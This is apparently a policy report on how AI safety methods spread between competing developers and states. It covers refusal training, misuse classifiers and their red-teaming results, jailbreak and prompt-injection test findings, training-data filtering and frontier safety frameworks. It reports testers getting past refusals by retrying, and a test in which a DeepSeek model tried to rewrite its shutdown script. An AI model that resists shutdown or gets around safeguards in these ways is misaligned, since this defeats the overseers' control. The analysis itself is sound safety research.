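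Concern about proliferation explains the American refusal to supply Pakistan better than the refusal to supply China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the nuclear powers it recognises from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and Pakistan is not a recognised power. Supplying locks to Pakistan could also have suggested that any country would receive American help once it had built a bomb. The treaty cannot explain the refusal to supply China, which it recognises as a nuclear power.

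Secrecy is a stronger alternative explanation for the Chinese case. A complex lock is harder to discuss without revealing the design of the warhead around it, so the United States might have refused to share it even if Chinese engineers had needed no tacit knowledge. Ding's theory and the secrecy explanation both predict that governments will withhold complex methods. They differ on whether close ties between engineers can make sharing possible, and only the Russian case provides evidence that they can.

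Russia is an ambiguous case because the United States also feared the theft of weapons or nuclear material after the Soviet collapse, and relations were unusually good. Governments decide whether weapons engineers may meet, so trust between the engineers could result from good political relations. Hecker's history has evidence of influence in both directions. Scientific visits between the United States and China increased sharply after the two governments established full relations in 1979, but Pete Millwood, a historian Hecker cites, argues that earlier scientific contacts helped establish those relations.

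More recent contacts with China suggest that trust between experts cannot replace political permission. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, building on long relationships between scientists. The American and Chinese governments had also opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing. But NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, says strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation. Experts still met at the centre in July 2026, but not on behalf of their governments.

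Ding's distinction is therefore most useful for predicting how much contact a transfer needs. Whether that contact can happen probably depends on politics. Hecker thinks Americans underestimate the benefits of allowing it, and he credits cooperation with improving China's security practices and nuclear regulation. He took part in such exchanges himself, which may affect his judgment, but the improvements he describes are a benefit that a theory about stolen secrets would not account for.

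### When safer weapons or cars encourage risk

Peter Feaver, another political scientist, has warned that helping a new nuclear power control its weapons can lead it to deploy them more dangerously. A government that fears accidents may store warheads in pieces, away from missiles and aircraft. If it trusts its locks and sensors, it may assemble the weapons, spread them among military units and keep them ready to fire. Each weapon is then less likely to explode by accident, but more weapons are exposed to theft, combat and mistaken orders.

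No nuclear weapon has ever exploded with nuclear force by accident, so nobody can measure the size of this effect. Researchers have much more data on cars. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman examined American rules that required seat belts and other safety equipment. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the rules. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths, partly because drivers who felt safer took more risks.

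In his national figures over time, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. Risk compensation should produce this pattern, because pedestrians face the faster driving without the protection of a belt. But his comparison of different states did not show the same pattern.

Later evidence is mostly against him. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths overall in the United States, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. The reduction was smaller than NHTSA had assumed, so engineering estimates can still be too optimistic.

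Crash records for electronic stability control support the same conclusion. They come from ordinary driving, so the reductions in crashes already reflect any extra risks drivers took because they had the system. Those risks may have reduced the benefit, but they did not come close to cancelling it.

These results may not apply to rival states or companies. A driver saves only a few minutes by going faster, but a government or company might gain a lasting advantage by taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* makes this argument about AI. The research group accepts that risk compensation usually leaves some of the benefit of safety equipment, but thinks competition could remove all of it.

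### What race models say about cheaper safety

In a typical race model, each competitor chooses between performance and safety. More performance improves its chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster that harms everyone. A new safety method lets a competitor have the same performance with less risk, or more performance with the same risk. If fear of disaster was the main reason it limited performance, it will use some of the gain to increase performance.

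A competitor that is already going as fast as it can cannot use a safety improvement to speed up, so the whole improvement reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety methods may help most when developers are reckless. Somewhat careful developers have slowed down because of the risk, and they may respond to a small improvement by speeding up. A large improvement is more likely to reduce risk, because they can reach their maximum speed without using up the whole safety gain.

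In a numerical example from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three AI companies race to build a system that surpasses human scientists. A catastrophe would destroy the future profits of all three, but a company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Each puts 50% of its computing power into making its models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

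Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. If the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by putting 61% of their computing power into capability research, so the chance falls only to 66%. The added speed cancels a quarter of the 12-point gain. A rule that made all three companies slow down together would reduce the risk to 6%, even without the better safety research.

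The 75% comes from an illustrative scenario, and Gan chose other values to make the model fit that scenario, so the numbers are not forecasts. They show that competitors can cancel out part of a safety improvement without cancelling all of it. In some models the total risk can rise, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions about how competitors win and how widely the improvement applies.

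The type of improvement also matters, because a method that only makes disasters less likely can encourage racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that face a danger only when their technology gets ahead of safety research. They always race if the danger is small enough, have reason to hold back together if it is large enough, and could settle into either pattern in between.

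Faster safety research has the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The safe limit rises faster, so companies that stay within it can advance more quickly and give up less by not racing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

The effect of help also depends on who receives it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models subsidies for computing power. In the model, subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its competitors usually improves safety, because a large enough advantage lets it stop worrying about them and spend more on precautions. Subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful often reduces safety.

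Hostility between states makes this problem harder. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival will usually wait until it has caught up before using a risky technology, but a laggard close behind a bitter enemy will cut corners on safety to get ahead. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing when the game would end, and falling behind led them to take more risks. A game with volunteers is weak evidence about governments, which have advisers, laws and much more to lose.

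### AI safety methods that rival states could share

Bucknall and colleagues raise similar concerns about AI. They ask whether working together would make AI more capable, help one rival more than the other, reveal secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. They think rivals could share verification and protocols more easily than infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | Possible joint work | Main dangers |
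|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a country has used | Inspectors learn about data centre security; a partner hides a backdoor |
| Protocols | Safety procedures, definitions of an AI incident, standards for protecting models from theft | Countries shape the rules to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and research software | A partner uses them to build harmful systems, or tampers with them |
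| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | Tests involving biological or nuclear weapons reveal secrets |

These are expert judgements about risk, and Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the areas' benefits. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It uses the history of PALs to argue that the United States might again want to make a competitor safer, but suggests it may be wiser to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting instead.

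Protocols resemble the first coded locks, because a country can use the idea without seeing how its rival builds anything. Several leading Chinese AI developers have signed voluntary safety commitments, so there is already some common ground. Training methods are harder to share. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, can make the model both safer and more useful, so sharing it would also improve a rival's products.

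Verification is harder than writing protocols, but it could do more to slow a race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that would each stop developing a dangerous technology if the other did. If they trust each other little, both continue until disaster. The same can happen if they are very slow to detect that a rival has decided to stop, even if each believes the other is rational. Faster detection usually helps, though at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

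Fear of backdoors may be easier to address in AI than in warheads. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them. A government could then inspect the software and build its own copy, whereas no nuclear power would publish a warhead's design. Open development does not remove the problem for specialised chips or data centre inspections, where a country may have to reveal sensitive details before its rival can check anything.

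The American and Chinese engineers who would do this work already have some contact. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign authors. The two governments have had much less contact. They met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss AI, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

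## Refusal training and misuse filters in AI models

The same training method can make an AI model more helpful and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Helpfulness sells the product, and the method spread quickly after OpenAI showed in 2022 how much users gained from it. Refusals mainly protect people who are not customers, and government tests in 2026 still found wide gaps between developers. Several leading companies also run filters that check requests and answers for weapons-related content, but these filters run on the company's computers and are not included when someone downloads an open-weight model.

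### From people's ratings to a trained model

A new language model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. It can then continue a passage, but it often doesn't do what a user asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) corrects this in three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. It gives every answer a score.
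3. The developer trains the original model to write answers that score highly. A penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour usually discourages odd answers that score well without being good.

If two answers have scores a and b, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The probability is 50% when the two answers score equally, 73% when the first scores one point more, and 95% when it scores three points more. Once the reward model works, the developer can score millions of answers without paying people to read them. The training also passes on the raters' mistakes, since human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*).

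In OpenAI's 2022 paper, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way. Meta used RLHF for the chat versions of Llama 2, which it released in July 2023 with weights that anyone could download. By 2025 RLHF was common, and open-source groups were publishing data, code and training recipes for improved versions.

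In the adoption condition, P (the profit lost because the product performs worse) was negative because the product improved. A laggard could see this advantage after using ChatGPT for an afternoon, without needing a law or a free licence.

### Refusals protect other people

A developer can teach refusals with the same three steps, by asking people to prefer a refusal when a request seeks help with a weapon, but the financial incentives are different. Refusals protect the possible victims of an attack, who have no influence over which model the attacker uses. Customers gain little from refusals and are worse off when the model refuses an innocent question. S (the profit on extra sales) is therefore close to zero, and A (the losses the company itself avoids) is small unless courts hold developers liable for attacks.

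The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has compared several Chinese models with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives results from September 2025 for three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic. When tested with a common jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

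The announcement had a political purpose. The Commerce Secretary used it to call reliance on foreign AI dangerous, and CAISI was carrying out a presidential plan to evaluate "adversary" systems. The choice of jailbreak may also have affected the size of the gap. Even so, a biased test would be unlikely to produce results as far apart as 94% and 8% for models with equally strong safeguards.

According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a Chinese government research institute tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025. It rated nine medium risk, three low risk and one a "controllable" risk. The institute has anonymised most of the results it reports, so buyers can't use them to choose a safer model.

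CAISI's later tests show some progress. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious questions about cyberattacks, even with a public jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of them. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

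CAISI tested the American models as the public receives them, with any filters switched on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without whatever filters Z.ai applies to its online service. The comparison is a fair guide to what a malicious user could obtain, but because it doesn't separate refusal training from filters, it probably makes the American companies' refusal training look better than it is.

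In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) states that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Moonshot had already planned to publish the model's weights, and TechInformed reported that it went ahead.

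### Where the laggards have improved

Some safeguards do protect the customer. A company that lets an AI agent handle its email does not want a hostile message to make the agent steal passwords. In 2025, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such malicious instructions than agents based on American models. In 2026, none of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded, although American closed models held out longer against attacks designed for each model.

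GLM-5.2 therefore resisted attacks on its own users while helping with exploits that could harm strangers, as the adoption condition predicts. The evidence is weak because it compares only two companies, and because GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious questions, which protects strangers. Exploit work is also an awkward case because security engineers build exploits to test their own systems, so a model that refused all such work would lose legitimate customers.

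Price gives buyers a strong reason to overlook weak refusals. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two models' costs on cyber tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving American use of Chinese open-weight models.

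Some laggards are based outside China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, one each from the United States, China and Europe.

### Filters that check requests and answers

Refusal training changes the model itself, while a misuse filter is a separate safeguard that checks the conversation and can block an answer the model would otherwise give.

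Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. The company writes a set of rules, the constitution, on what the model may and may not discuss about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It uses AI to generate examples of allowed and forbidden conversations from the rules, then trains the filters to tell them apart. The first version had one filter for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

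Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a much cheaper successor, which works in three stages:

1. A probe monitors every exchange. It takes numbers that the model computes anyway while writing, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful.
2. If the probability exceeds a threshold, a second AI model reads the request and the answer together. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic.
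3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the second model, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses results the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations for each word or part of a word. Even a small separate AI model would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

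In a comparison of four designs, paid testers tried to extract answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
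| Cheap filter first, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a filter and probe combined | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The new system uses 3.5% as much compute as the earlier filters. If the earlier filters added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the new system adds roughly 0.8%.

The security results are encouraging but are based on few discovered weaknesses. Testers found one serious weakness in the final design in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. At the first design's rate, they would have found between three and four, so luck could account for some of the improvement. Nobody in the programme got detailed answers to all eight questions, but the third design had also passed that test before outside experts broke it with substantial effort and automated tools. All the researchers worked at Anthropic, which sells the models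 that the filters protect.

The refusal rate is also hard to interpret, because it counts correct and mistaken refusals together and averages over all users. If biology makes up 1% of traffic and accounts for all the refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the filter blocks 5% of biology questions. Anthropic had this sort of problem with Claude Fable 5. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Computing is now a minor part of the safety tax of these filters, and most of the rest is P, the business lost from scientists with innocent questions.

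### Which developers added filters, and when

Anthropic activated stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Its filter first checks whether a conversation concerns biology and, if so, sends it to a second check that uses more computing power. Bengio and colleagues report that Google DeepMind had also strengthened its safeguards by November 2025, and they list deployment controls and real-time monitoring among the measures the three companies reported.

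The three leaders adopted misuse filters within a year of Anthropic's first paper, though no law specifically required them. They may not have learned the method from one another, since their models were reaching similar levels of ability at about the same time. A competitor that copies Anthropic's published design still has to write its own rules, generate examples and pay people to attack the result.

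DeepSeek also runs safety filters on its online service, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. In a November 2026 test by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% with them. The test did not concern weapons, so it does not show that DeepSeek has an equivalent of Anthropic's classifiers.

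### Why filters cannot bind an open-weight model

Someone who downloads a model's weights does not get the misuse filter, which is a separate program on the developer's servers. The developer could publish the filter too, but could not make users run it. A developer that releases weights also gives up the power to ban users, fix weaknesses as they emerge or withdraw the model.

Refusal training is retained when a model's weights are copied, but users can often reverse it easily. The same is true of several stronger methods. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid "unlearning", a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

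The ability to do harm is spreading faster than the safeguards. UK AISI found that in mid-2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed models in cyber skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap persists, a filter on a leading closed model delays misuse by several months, after which an attacker can use an open model of similar ability.

DeepSeek acknowledged the problem in a risk policy it published on 3 December 2026. The company will approve online and open-weight releases separately, and will turn off the server-side filters when it tests any model it intends to open, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Testing without the filters at least measures what a person who downloads the model would receive. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. Liu doubts whether companies will keep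 voluntary safety commitments that conflict with their commercial interests.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same text, with or without documents related to biological weapons.

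Their filter searched every document for terms on a blocklist and kept the 92% or so that had fewer than two. A small AI classifier could then check the remaining 8% and restore harmless ones, such as ordinary biology papers. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist had caught. The full two-stage process used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, or about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

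The filtered models did no better than chance on one of the two tests of weapons-related biology, and kept their general abilities. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, but the models remained resistant to this training. Attackers had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

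Ordinary use can also weaken safeguards that a developer adds after the main training. When the researchers trained the models further on Wikipedia articles, as a business might train a model on its own documents, a leading safeguard of this kind quickly stopped working. The filtered models gained no knowledge of the dangerous material from this training.

However, filtering has a serious gap, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with such a search tool could read the documents directly, so the model may add little. This argument holds for simple facts, but it is less reassuring if the hard part is combining many documents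 into a working plan.

The experiment was also small. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models tested, and a larger model might work out some of the information the filter removed. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined attacker could use far more computing power. The tests measured factual knowledge, which experts consider a rough stand-in for dangerous skills, and did not measure the ability to make a weapon.

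Filtering training data is better suited to preventing help with biological weapons than help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 readily helped with exploit development, but filtering out that ability is difficult. Bengio and colleagues note that strong coding ability is highly valuable for legitimate work and also useful for attacks, so a developer can't remove one use without damaging the other. Removing virology papers is a much smaller commercial loss.

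The method is unusually cheap for a laggard because O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models. On a training run costing $100 million, filtering at 0.83% of the computing would cost about $830,000 plus engineers' time, though the company itself would gain almost nothing from it. The company must filter the data before training, since applying the method to a finished model means retraining it from scratch.

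By August 2025, some frontier developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer filters its data thoroughly or only nominally.

### Free safety tools and who uses them

Several leaders have released safety tools openly, without the confidentiality that Microsoft requires for PhotoDNA. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) is a downloadable model that classifies requests and answers by type of danger. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) applies a written policy that the user supplies. Anthropic's Petri (2025) uses AI agents to test how a model behaves in simulated situations. UK AISI's Inspect (2024) is software for running evaluations.

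The Llama Guard filter is openly released, but a company that installs it still has to accept some mistaken refusals. The testing tools Petri and Inspect only measure problems, so a company that finds one still has to fix it.

Inspect has clearly spread between governments. CAISI, a US government center, used it to rebuild a test of exploit development and to run a science test that OpenAI had created. Sharing the tool saves work and makes results easier to compare, but CAISI's use of it doesn't show that it has reached careless developers.

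Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for safeguards, resistance to hijacking or cyberattack skills, although the testing tool Inspect had been free for two years. Z.ai may have run such tests privately, but access to free tools did not lead it to publish results that buyers and regulators could check, and CAISI had to produce them.

There is better evidence that a laggard has used published safety documents. DeepSeek's new policy refers to the categories of unacceptable risk in a framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had published. This is a modest step, because borrowing a definition takes far fewer resources than running a filter.

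Download counts for these tools would be a poor measure of adoption, because students and researchers download them too, and a developer can install a filter without switching it on. Concordia's comparison of 40% and 12% is more informative because it measures the effect of a company's filters in use. Running the same test on several companies' services, with and without filters, would show which companies had put working filters in place and which had only adopted a policy.

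### Do refusals carry over when a developer copies a leader's answers?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It is a cheap way to catch up, and the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If distillation also transferred refusals, leading developers would be unintentionally spreading their safety training to laggards.

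Some refusal behaviour may carry over when a model is trained on a leader's answers. The training data will include refusals if the leader's model refused anything, and narrow training can have broad effects. Bengio and colleagues describe models that were trained to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Training on a small number of refusals might generalise in the same way.

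But a developer seeking capabilities has little reason to collect refusals. It will mostly ask leading models to solve mathematical and programming problems, which they rarely refuse to do. If one answer in a thousand were a refusal, a set of a million answers would contain 1,000 refusals, and the developer could delete most of them with a simple text search. Any tendency to refuse that its model learned from the rest might fade during later training, as some safeguards did in the Wikipedia experiment.

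The government tests are consistent with refusals transferring only weakly through distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 lags on the hardest exploits. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on American models' answers, it did not pick up their pattern of refusing to help with attacks. GLM-5.2 is partial evidence of stronger transfer, since it refused most openly malicious requests, but Z.ai could have trained those refusals itself.

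None of these tests can distinguish between the explanations, because CAISI and UK AISI examined finished models without controlling how their developers had trained them. An experiment that could do so would train two copies of a model on answers from a leading developer's model, with the refusals removed for one copy, and compare how the two respond to dangerous requests.

Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, may limit the spread of dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite a small experiment in which other researchers used distillation on filtered data to suppress a capability, which suggests that a new model does not easily learn what the copied answers leave out. If a leader's filter blocks answers about weapons, a competitor's model cannot learn from those answers. It can still learn the same material from scientific papers in its own training data,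 unless the competitor filters them too.

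## Frontier safety frameworks at AI companies

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its AI models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025. Competitors can copy a framework more easily than a filter or a training method, because it consists mostly of promises about what the company will do later. The promises vary widely in strength, and several leading companies have weakened theirs, partly because they expect competitors that are less careful to keep developing AI.

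### One if-then commitment

At the centre of a framework are if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the company will put certain safeguards in place. One example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns chemical and biological weapons:

- **If** a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them,
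- **then** Anthropic will run filters at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers, control who is exempt from them, keep testing for jailbreaks, and protect the model's weights from theft.

Anthropic acted on an earlier version of this commitment in May 2025, when it activated stronger protections with Claude Opus 4.

Developers can't easily tell when a model has reached a capability threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

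*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides a framework into four parts. Risk identification is finding out what could go wrong. Risk analysis sets how much risk is acceptable and which measurements should trigger action. Risk treatment covers the safeguards. Risk governance establishes who decides, who can object and who checks.

### From one company to twelve

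Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The two companies may have copied Anthropic, but they were also building similar models and might have written frameworks anyway.

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, a larger group of companies pledged to publish frameworks and to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The Korean company Naver published its framework that year, and Amazon and the Emirati company G42 followed in 2025, according to the references in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

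Stelling and colleagues found that twelve signatories had kept the pledge and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework. Outsiders could easily check this pledge, as they could the carmakers' braking pledge, yet a third of these 18 signatories did not keep it.

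DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did sign a set of Chinese safety commitments, which ask companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines". The Future of Life Institute says voluntary commitments are common in the United States, while draft laws and government standards that are not yet in force are common in China. It says companies are not obviously more likely to follow one kind than the other. It also thinks the scarcity of voluntary commitments in China may partly reflect regulators' different expectations, so a missing framework is weaker evidence of carelessness there than in the United States or Europe.

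### What the twelve frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework scores 0% if it does not mention the practice, 50% if it describes the practice reasonably well but with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The four parts count equally towards the total.

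They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best version of every practice found in any of the twelve frameworks:

peer ceiling = the sum, over all criteria, of (weight of the criterion × highest score any company achieved on it)

Suppose there were only two criteria, with equal weight. One company scores 90% and 10%, and another scores 10% and 50%. Their averages are 50% and 30%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 70%.

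| Company | Overall | Risk analysis | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
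| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 39% | 75% |

The median company could triple its score by copying what its competitors had already written down. Some good practices come from companies that score badly overall. Naver, for example, scored 10% in total but 90% for giving its board or a board risk committee the final decision. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five most advanced at the time.

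### Methods not adopted and methods not yet invented

The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points. Companies can close it with existing practices, since banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. G42 has a management committee for AI risk. OpenAI has a group that advises its leaders on safety, and Anthropic has an executive responsible for its policy and lets staff report breaches anonymously. But seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and eight on having an executive risk officer.

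In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39%. No company states its acceptable risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of a disaster, or sets a numerical target for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may have an adoption problem, because companies don't use the mature methods that exist, while risk analysis may have an innovation problem, because nobody has developed the methods yet.

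The distinction matters because a free licence or a published example can only spread a method that already exists. Loss of control over an AI system is a good example of the innovation problem. The median score for safeguards against it was 6%, and even the leading companies mostly described planned research.

Some of the gap in risk analysis looks more like reluctance, though. Anthropic's researchers have measured how many serious weaknesses testers find in its filters per million attempts, so a company could include such a number in its framework. Other companies have removed numbers they once had. xAI's final framework left out specific capability thresholds that appeared in a draft. Google DeepMind described one danger level as AI speeding up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 pace, then replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

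Cost probably explains some of the governance gap too. In the adoption condition, C (the cost of integration) is small because a risk officer's salary is trivial for these companies. But P (the profit lost from a worse or later product) could be large if the officer can delay a launch. OpenAI's framework reserves "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks" for its leadership.

### How far to trust the scores

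SaferAI scored documents, so a company can get a low score despite good unpublished safety practices if its framework is short, or a high score for a detailed framework it ignores. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The criteria also give credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to ever be triggered.

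The small differences between companies' scores mean little. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind, but on AI Lab Watch, which also counts safety research and model cards, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. A company far from the frontier can also promise a lot, because it may never build a model dangerous enough to test the promise.

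These problems make the ranking doubtful but hardly affect the finding that the frameworks are vague, because anyone can check whether a document contains a number or names a committee. SaferAI also published the quotations behind all 780 scores.

### Meta rises and xAI falls

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts used evidence up to 3 June to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety tests, incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers.

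| Company | Overall grade | Grade for framework | Framework in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Updated May 2026 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Updated April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Updated April 2026 |
| Meta | D+ | C− | Updated April 2026 |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | None |
| xAI | F | D | Updated August 2025 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | None until December 2026 |
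| Mistral | F | F | None |

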